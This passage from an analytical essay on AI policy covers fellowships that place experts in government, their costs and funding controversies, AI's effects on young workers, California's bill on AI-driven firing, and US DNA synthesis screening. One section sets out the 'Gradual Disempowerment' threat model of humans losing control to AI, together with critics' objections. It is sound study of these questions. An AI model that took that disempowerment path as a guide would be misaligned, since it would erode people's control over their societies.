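2. In April and May, they look for a host. Fellows choose which organisations to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. The host has to want the fellow too.
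3. By August, they start full-time work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

Horizon funds fellows for one or two years, and they can spend the first at a think tank and the second in government. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. For 2027 Horizon offers between $78,000 and more than $190,000, depending on experience. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want salaries high enough to attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards.

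The programme has grown quickly. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* counted more than a dozen AI fellows. The notice for the 2026 cohort mentioned over 85 fellows and alumni, and the 2027 notice mentioned over 100.

Horizon also claims to have supported more than 150 career transitions in three years. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the fellowship has placed just over 100 experts, so the other 50 or so transitions would have to come from other programmes. The most likely source is the Career Accelerator, a part-time remote course that began in April 2025 and offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon had approved 15 career grants, according to Horizon Institute for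 Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. The claim is therefore plausible, but Horizon may be counting a grant to someone still looking for a job as a "transition", as well as a two-year placement in the Senate.

### TechCongress, IAPS and Talos

TechCongress is older than the Horizon Fellowship and places technologists only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years as a congressional staffer, when he struggled to find experts who could answer his questions about technology. He copied a programme that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 people.

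TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026 (Roll Call reports 16) and describes what each works on. Nine of the descriptions mention AI, on topics that include energy, the future of work and national security. The other fellows work on subjects such as privacy, semiconductors and the modernisation of Congress. None of the 15 descriptions mentions alignment or loss of control.

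The fellowship run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is closer to AI safety. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* introduces 28 people, 10 of them senior. They include a retired army officer, a Marine Corps pilot, a German local politician and a student interested in hardware that could verify how countries use AI chips. Several already work in government, so the programme also gives officials a way to learn about AI. The Talos Fellowship in Brussels trains people for careers in European AI policy and arranges placements that last months rather than years.

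The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship takes a different approach, training mid-career staff who work in Congress or the administration. Politicians already listen to these staff, who need only to learn about AI. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right.

### How many people work on AI policy

In 2022 the forum commenter Locke_USA compared the 25th specialist in applied AI policy with the 200th technical researcher. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a fuller count. McAleese estimated the full-time staff of each AI safety organisation he listed, and his totals were about 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

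Part of the difference between 25 and 500 comes from how the two were defined. Locke_USA meant people who did good applied work on policy, while McAleese counted everyone outside technical research, regardless of the type or quality of their work. McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 are easier to compare with each other. They suggest that the technical side had three times as many people in 2022 but only slightly more in 2025, so the argument that policy is more neglected is now weaker.

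A count of safety organisations can also miss people who work elsewhere, such as a Horizon alumna on the staff of a Senate committee or an economist at the Department of Labor who studies automation. The fellowships are meant to supply such people.

### What happens to the fellows

The charity Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, evaluated Horizon mainly through interviews with fellows and people who know the policy world. Its report, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with confidence.

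A retention rate of 100% is impressive, but it would be high even if the fellowship had no effect, because Horizon deliberately selects people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Many of them might have found another way into government. The interviews don't settle this either. Fellows have good reason to think well of a programme that paid them and found them a job, and even if it influenced their decisions, they might have made the same ones without it.

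Horizon already assesses applicants with interviews and work tests, so a researcher could estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second worked in policy five years later, the fellowship would have changed about one career in five.

TechCongress has been running long enough to give a better idea of what fellows do later. Moore told Roll Call that two thirds of its graduates move into public service and non-profit organisations. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that five of the 2025 fellows took permanent jobs in Congress, bringing the number of alumni on congressional staffs to 35, about a quarter of everyone it has placed. These figures also have no comparison group, but they suggest that Horizon's 100% will fall as its alumni get older.

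Fellows' work is harder to trace to particular decisions. One of Horizon's first fellows helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask programme, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. Another worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee then hired the fellow full-time. Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed in the Speaker's office, helped write a report on competition in digital markets and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Each fellow brought scarce knowledge to something that mattered, but there is no way to tell whether the programme, the policy or the report would have been worse without that fellow, and none of the three had much to do with misaligned AI.

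### What one additional person costs

The fellowship's cost per person added to policy depends heavily on what fellows would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 fellows cost $150,000 each, or $6 million in total, and that half of them stay in policy. If half of those 20 would have gone into policy anyway, the programme has added ten people at a cost of $600,000 each.

More generally, let c be the cost of a fellow, r the share who stay, and q the share of those who would have come anyway. Then each additional person costs

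c / [r(1 − q)].

The table shows the result for 40 fellows under other assumptions.

| Share who stay | Of those, share who would have come anyway | Additional people | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | $600,000 |
| Two thirds | 50% | about 13 | $450,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 | $300,000 |
| 100% | 90% | 4 | $1.5 million |
| 50% | 90% | 2 | $3 million |

Nobody has measured the share of fellows who would have entered government anyway, though it matters more here than the retention rate that the programmes advertise. If that share is 90% rather than 50%, each additional person the programmes keep in government costs five times as much, whereas raising retention from 50% to 100% only halves the cost.

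The figure of $150,000 is realistic for one year, though perhaps a little low. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for grant seekers, gives a salary of $113,000 for most fellows in the 2026 cohort. Adding $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving brings the total to up to $134,000. That leaves at least $16,000 per fellow for selection, training and Horizon's own staff. A second year of funding would nearly double the cost.

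The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Fellows who later leave policy have still done a year or two of work for their host. The fellowship may also have brought someone into policy three years earlier than they would have entered anyway, which matters a great deal to people who expect advanced AI soon. On the other hand, a senator's office gains nothing from a Horizon fellow if it would otherwise have taken an equally good one from TechCongress.

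Congress could also fund its own experts, as it did between 1972 and the 1990s through its Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports for congressional committees, and its board was split equally between the two parties. It cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. The same money would pay for more than 600 fellows at $150,000 each, but fellows leave after a year or two and each advises one office.

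### Who pays, and what they want

The longest-running criticism of Horizon concerns its donors. Politico reported in 2023 that the three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had paid for the first cohort, and its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, described the arrangement as covert influence.

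Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their funders. Raji also thought that licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

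Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. The hosts decide what fellows work on. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that its 2017 grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no shares. Levine also argued that rules for frontier AI would burden rich companies most and so help their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work.

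The financial complaint is weaker. An Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed licensing a few months earlier, which is odd if Moskovitz's network was promoting licences for the company's benefit. The complaint about attention is harder to answer, because a donor can influence policy without giving anyone instructions. If a programme mostly recruits people who worry about catastrophic risks, its fellows will bring that worry to offices that have no other expert to consult. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped that language.

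By late 2025 the criticism was coming from the right and had shifted to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. The newspaper also found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's site mentioned work on export controls, and both had received offers to stay in government. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship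 shaping coverage of their pet issue* later extended the charge to programmes that pay journalists.

Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified a clause in a bill that a fellow wrote to please a donor. This is weak evidence that no fellow did so, because congressional staff do most of their work anonymously and several of the offices declined to comment. For the same reasons, supporters who want to credit fellows with influence will find it hard to prove. A supporter who counts the Banks bill as a success for the fellowship must accept the critics' premise that the fellow influenced it.

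David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who is behind the fellows. Horizon's accounts only partly meet that request. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in donations from tax filings for 2022 to 2024. About $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. More than half came through three large charities that manage money for other donors, whom the list does not name. Horizon can say it has many funders, but an outsider can't tell how many of them belong to the same network.

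Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire such people itself. Zwetsloot largely agrees and has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those hires, an office without a fellow will probably get more of its advice from companies, which have a more direct interest in the outcome than any foundation does.

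### Research, advocacy and new institutions

Some people who share Horizon's concerns about AI think the field trains too many people for the wrong work. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, complained that AI governance had too much abstract research and too little advocacy. He estimated from LinkedIn profiles that the field had three researchers for every advocate. If that ratio applied to all of McAleese's 500 non-technical workers, only about 125 would be trying to get a policy adopted.

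Michael Dickens reached a similar conclusion in a review of the field that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. He argues that a policy paper reduces risk only if a government or company adopts its recommendations, and that few people write legislation or take it to lawmakers. Research also takes time to produce results, and although it would be ideal to spend 10 or 20 years building a consensus before campaigning for it, Dickens doubts there is time. He is not very worried about flawed laws, since legislators can improve them later. In the historical examples he looked at briefly, weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

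Both men have limitations as judges of this. Green-Lowe's own organisation did advocacy and depended on donors who valued it. Dickens spent three months on the whole review and acknowledges that he has no background in policy. He also reports that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. The ratio alone proves little, because one good advocate can use the work of several researchers. But neither man argues for advocacy without substance. One of Dickens's top recommendations is to draft laws against extreme risks, which takes a good deal of research, though more practical research than Green-Lowe was complaining about.

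Horizon can't do much to correct this imbalance. It takes no policy positions, and its fellows work for their hosts, so in Congress they are among the people advocates try to persuade. A well-informed fellow can recognise a good proposal and explain it to a senator, but someone else has to bring it. If Horizon instead chose fellows for their commitment to a set of AI laws and paid them to work in the Senate, its critics would be right about it, so other organisations need to employ the advocates.

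Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, argued in 2026 that the field lacks founders of new institutions. A fellowship prepares people for existing jobs. If nobody has set up an organisation to draft model laws or inspect data centres, training more graduates in policy won't get that work done. As a funder, Muehlhauser was well placed to notice which proposals never arrived, though his job also made him likely to focus on a shortage of organisations.

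However, the founders of the fellowships had been employees first. Moore had been a congressional staffer and Zwetsloot had recruited for a think tank, and each started an organisation to fix a shortage that had frustrated him at work. Houed, the TechCongress fellow from the Speaker's office, spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, which aims to make the US government more effective. A fellowship may therefore produce founders too, but years later and in small numbers. The cost calculation counts a founder the same as an assistant who answers a senator's questions about AI, but if one of its ten additional people founded another Horizon, that could matter more than everything the other nine did.

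## AI and jobs: measuring the effects and writing the rules

Jobs are the part of AI policy farthest from alignment. When an insurer replaces its claims clerks with an AI system, they lose their jobs because the system works as intended.

Job loss from AI is a structural risk in Dafoe's sense, because no single person or firm could prevent the harm when thousands of firms each replace a few clerks. Every firm may be acting reasonably, and one that refuses to replace its clerks may lose its customers to competitors that do.

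Dafoe compared smoking to what he calls existential risk factors, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. One of his examples is a world that has become more unequal, less democratic and "inhospitable to human labor". He suggests governments in such a world might become less competent, and so worse at handling every other danger. So far researchers have made progress only on the first step in this sequence, the effect of AI on employment.

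### Losing control without a takeover

Some researchers think displacing workers could itself lead to catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if every AI system followed its instructions. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
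2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when a company uses its profits to lobby for weaker laws.
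6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the second step. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to paying workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects citizens even more than elections do. They point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and can give their citizens less attention. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might become similar.

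Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing those companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly "stopgaps", since firms and countries that ignore them would gain an advantage. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

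Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised an objection with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors. If people own all the AI systems, he said, they also receive the profits, so they don't become poorer. This is true of people as a group, but many own very little. Owners would also be more financially vulnerable than they are now. A worker who loses her savings can still live on her wages, but someone who lives on investments relies entirely on the state to protect those investments.

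Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that these risks are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment or by an extreme concentration of power. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He also asks why societies couldn't deal with gradual problems as they emerge, even if they might not be able to do so with a sudden takeover. Much of this disagreement is about whom the AI is aligned with. A system aligned with a ministry may serve citizens badly, and aligning it more closely with the ministry would not help them.

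The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario contains almost no politics. Its feedback only makes things worse, he argues, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance to change the course of events. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. Neither side has much evidence about who would win, because AI has not yet displaced workers on anything near the scale the scenario requires.

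### How many firms use AI?

To know whether that is changing, a government first has to find out who uses AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

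The change in wording makes the figures easy to misread. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June matched those plans. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. An unknown part of the increase came from the new wording, so the two series together do not show that use doubled in under a year.

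Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 32% of workers because large firms are more likely to use it. The 32% figure counts everyone at those firms, whether or not they use AI themselves, and doesn't measure the threat to their jobs. A McKinsey survey found that 78% of respondents worked for an employer that used AI. With estimates this far apart, a senator could cite an official-looking number to argue either that AI use is widespread or that it is rare.

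Government statisticians did most of this work. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* filing, the White House budget office approved a detailed set of AI questions in May 2025 on condition that the bureau first test them on respondents. AI policy specialists outside government also contributed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged the bureau to collect better data on AI in another of its surveys, and cited the McKinsey figure. But the think tank also praised the progress the bureau had already made, so it is hard to credit the think tank with getting the government to measure AI use.

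### What has happened to young workers

Surveys of firms can't show what happens to their employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment growth in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

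Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them.

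Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown that AI is the cause. They tested several other explanations, with mixed results.

- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back. By November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position relative to other jobs, but for young workers they went on falling by another 18 percentage points. A return to normal can't explain that part.
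- **Interest rates.** These began to rise in March 2022. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them leaves the estimate almost unchanged.
- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 points to 6, which could easily be chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling. Or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.
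- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link with AI remained.

The firms in the ADP payroll data may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs in that data. In a large national survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which is small enough to be noise. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

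Other studies reach different conclusions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the US and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so it can't explain any decline that began earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard called their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Several American studies found no general loss of employment in jobs exposed to AI, and the payroll data show none either when workers of all ages are counted together.

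AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, though nobody knows by how much. This effect is much smaller than the loss of economic power that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but that isn't strong evidence against their view. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over all of them. If the model is right, good employment figures today are weak evidence about what happens later.

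### What AI specialists added

Labour economists ran this study, but their main measure of exposure to AI came from people who knew the technology. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, most of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, devised it by judging how far a language model could help with each task in a job, which takes some knowledge of language models.

But the study might have reached much the same result without the OpenAI team's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, including one from 2018, and each time found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 10% to 13%.

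Anthropic's data would be harder to replace. The company classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand a task over or use Claude to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but showed no similar pattern where users mostly get help. A government might want to encourage one kind of use and prepare for the effects of the other. But the company decides how to classify its data and what to publish. An agency with its own AI specialists could check the classification or ask for data the company had not thought to collect.

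AI governance organisations also employ people who study work. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study in which Manning and Aguirre examined which workers could adapt if they lost their jobs to AI. Sam Manning, one of the four people who devised the exposure measure, had by then moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI. His work combines economics with an understanding of AI, and training in alignment would add little to it.

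### California's bill on firing by AI

In 2026 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Workers would have a right to know that their employer had used AI and could ask to see the data. For example, if a warehouse's software recommended firing a packer for working too slowly, a manager would have to look into it and might discover that the packer's scanner was broken.

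McNerney, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, is a mathematician who once co-chaired the AI caucus in the US Congress. The state's labour federation sponsored his first attempt in 2025, and Law360 reports that business groups opposed it. That bill also covered hiring and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would burden firms that used "even the most innocuous tools" and that it failed to address misuse directly, the trade publication HR Dive reported. McNerney then introduced a bill on firing and discipline.

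Workers already had some protection without the bill. After the veto, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, told employers to follow the state privacy agency's rules, which already covered notice, access to data and opting out of automated decisions. The guide also predicted that legislators would try again in 2026. The bill would mainly add the human check. A senator, unions, business groups and a governor shaped its terms through ordinary bargaining, and it is hard to see where an AI safety fellow would have changed the result.

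Such a fellow could be more useful in making the check work. People who supervise automated systems tend to approve what the computer recommends, especially when they are busy. A manager who confirmed 200 dismissals in an afternoon might meet the requirement on paper without reviewing any of them. Researchers who study how people oversee AI face the same problem, and could advise an agency on how to test reviewers, for instance by inserting cases where the recommendation is plainly wrong.

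The bill also fails to address the problem that the payroll data point to, because rules on firing cannot help graduates who are never hired. Only the earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, covered hiring. Even a rule on automated hiring decisions would do little for these graduates if firms advertised fewer jobs. A bill to monitor AI job losses might at least have helped legislators learn how many people were in this position. In *Punching In*, Marr (2026) listed one among the workplace bills still pending that June.

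### Does labour policy make catastrophe less likely?

If the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, labour policy bears directly on the risk of catastrophe, but the California bill is the kind of measure that Kulveit and colleagues call a stopgap. It would keep a person involved in one kind of decision but do nothing to keep human work valuable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the job losses, by meeting people's needs. Meeting those needs would require something closer to a new system of income than a rule about dismissals.

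Labour policy could also affect the risk of a sudden AI takeover. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author wrote that he was interested in the subject partly because he thought gradual disempowerment made a takeover more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if governments work well and 20% if they work badly, and that mass unemployment raises the chance that they work badly from 30% to 50%. Mass unemployment would then raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 13% to 15%. A policy that prevented half of the political damage would lower that chance by one percentage point, which would be a very large benefit. But nobody has measured how much unemployment affects the way governments handle AI, and if it has almost no effect, the benefit is close to zero.

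A good labour policy could even slightly increase the danger of an AI takeover, if a slowdown is the best hope of avoiding one. Jedlička expects people to organise against changes they dislike, and workers who have lost their jobs may be among the first to demand that governments slow AI down. Generous support for them might weaken that demand.

The case for helping displaced workers doesn't depend on any of this. A packer whom software has wrongly marked as slow deserves a hearing whether or not AI threatens humanity. But for someone choosing a career mainly to prevent catastrophe, the benefit of labour policy is indirect, and many economists and union officials already work on it. Labour policy may matter more because it gets legislators used to AI. California's legislature passed the firing bill in the same session as a pair of bills from McNerney and his colleague Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.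 *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* discusses that pair alongside the state's safety rules for frontier AI. But McNerney knew about AI long before he wrote a labour bill, so his career doesn't show that work on jobs gets politicians interested in catastrophic risks.

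## Screening DNA orders against misuse

An AI model that does what its user asks could give someone instructions for starting an epidemic, but not the pathogen. To build a virus from its published genetic sequence, that person would need DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. Those companies can check each order before filling it. Locke_USA argued in 2022 that misuse needs policy even when alignment is solved, and DNA screening is a good place to look for evidence of this.

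### How a supplier checks an order

A customer sends the supplier a sequence as a text file, and the supplier makes the matching molecule and ships it. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins before making the molecule. If the supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use (Gammack, an industry executive, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). It then fills, delays or rejects the order. For example, it might send a fragment of a dangerous virus to a virologist working on a vaccine at a known university, but not to a new customer who names no institution.

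DNA suppliers check the sequence and the buyer, so screening works the same way whether the customer copied the sequence from a journal or got it from an AI model. It works for any model and doesn't require AI companies to cooperate.

One careless supplier can undo much of the protection that screening provides. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

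That secrecy matters because an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening by ordering from one of them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being refused. In three random attempts, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the first refusal leads to a report that stops the others. A good screening system therefore needs reporting and nearly complete coverage as well as accurate software.

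### Thirteen years of voluntary guidance

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and government. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and policy analysts then recommended common guidelines. In 2009 leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a shared protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

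The US health department (HHS) published a draft of its own guidance that November, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and issued the final version in 2010. Companies and outside analysts had already done much of the technical work. The guidance was voluntary. The industry updated its standard in 2017 and the department revised its guidance in October 2023, but compliance was still optional.

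The larger suppliers knew how to screen and many did, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the delay. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an "honor system". Screening costs money, slows some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale.

Concern about AI helped to change this. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in the same month as the revised guidance, led six months later to the White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Anyone who received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The White House could attach this condition to grants without a new law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* roughly estimates that three quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so the condition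 had considerable reach.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out the framework's two stages. From April 2025 suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. From October 2026 the threshold would fall to 50, and suppliers would also look for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous. Outside experts at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped put the rules into practice with *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which includes a sample form for suppliers and tables of the requirements.

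Screening guidance stayed voluntary for 13 years, then became a funding condition within six months of an executive order about AI. The people who put DNA screening into that order probably brought the requirement forward. It might have come eventually without them, since the pandemic had made biological risks more prominent and other governments were also working on screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

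### Eighteen months of uncertainty

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the screening framework remained in place. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed an order on biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens.

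In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the science office to involve Congress early, arguing in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that clearer authority from Congress would help the government regulate DNA sales outside federally funded research. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the administration called for replacing suppliers' own declarations with enforcement and for a way to share information about suspicious customers.

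The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. In September 2026, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* said the administration had largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. Suppliers could not be sure which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May order had revoked the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the second stage to begin on 13 October 2026, and noted that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to comply.

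The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains its terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

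The new policy has penalties that the voluntary guidance lacked. A researcher who violates it can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy will not be in full force until October 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it has changed what suppliers do.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews with the journal *Science* in which biosecurity experts gave qualified praise to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the rules would make misuse harder, but worried about buyers who split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not existing ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the old machines but don't have to.

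Drew Endy of Stanford was concerned about NIST, which has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers, all quickly and with uncertain funding. A biologist who joined NIST to design those tests might do more for screening in 2027 than another adviser recommending that the government require it. Without the money to hire such people, NIST may have to certify suppliers it has barely tested.

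### What Congress has left undone

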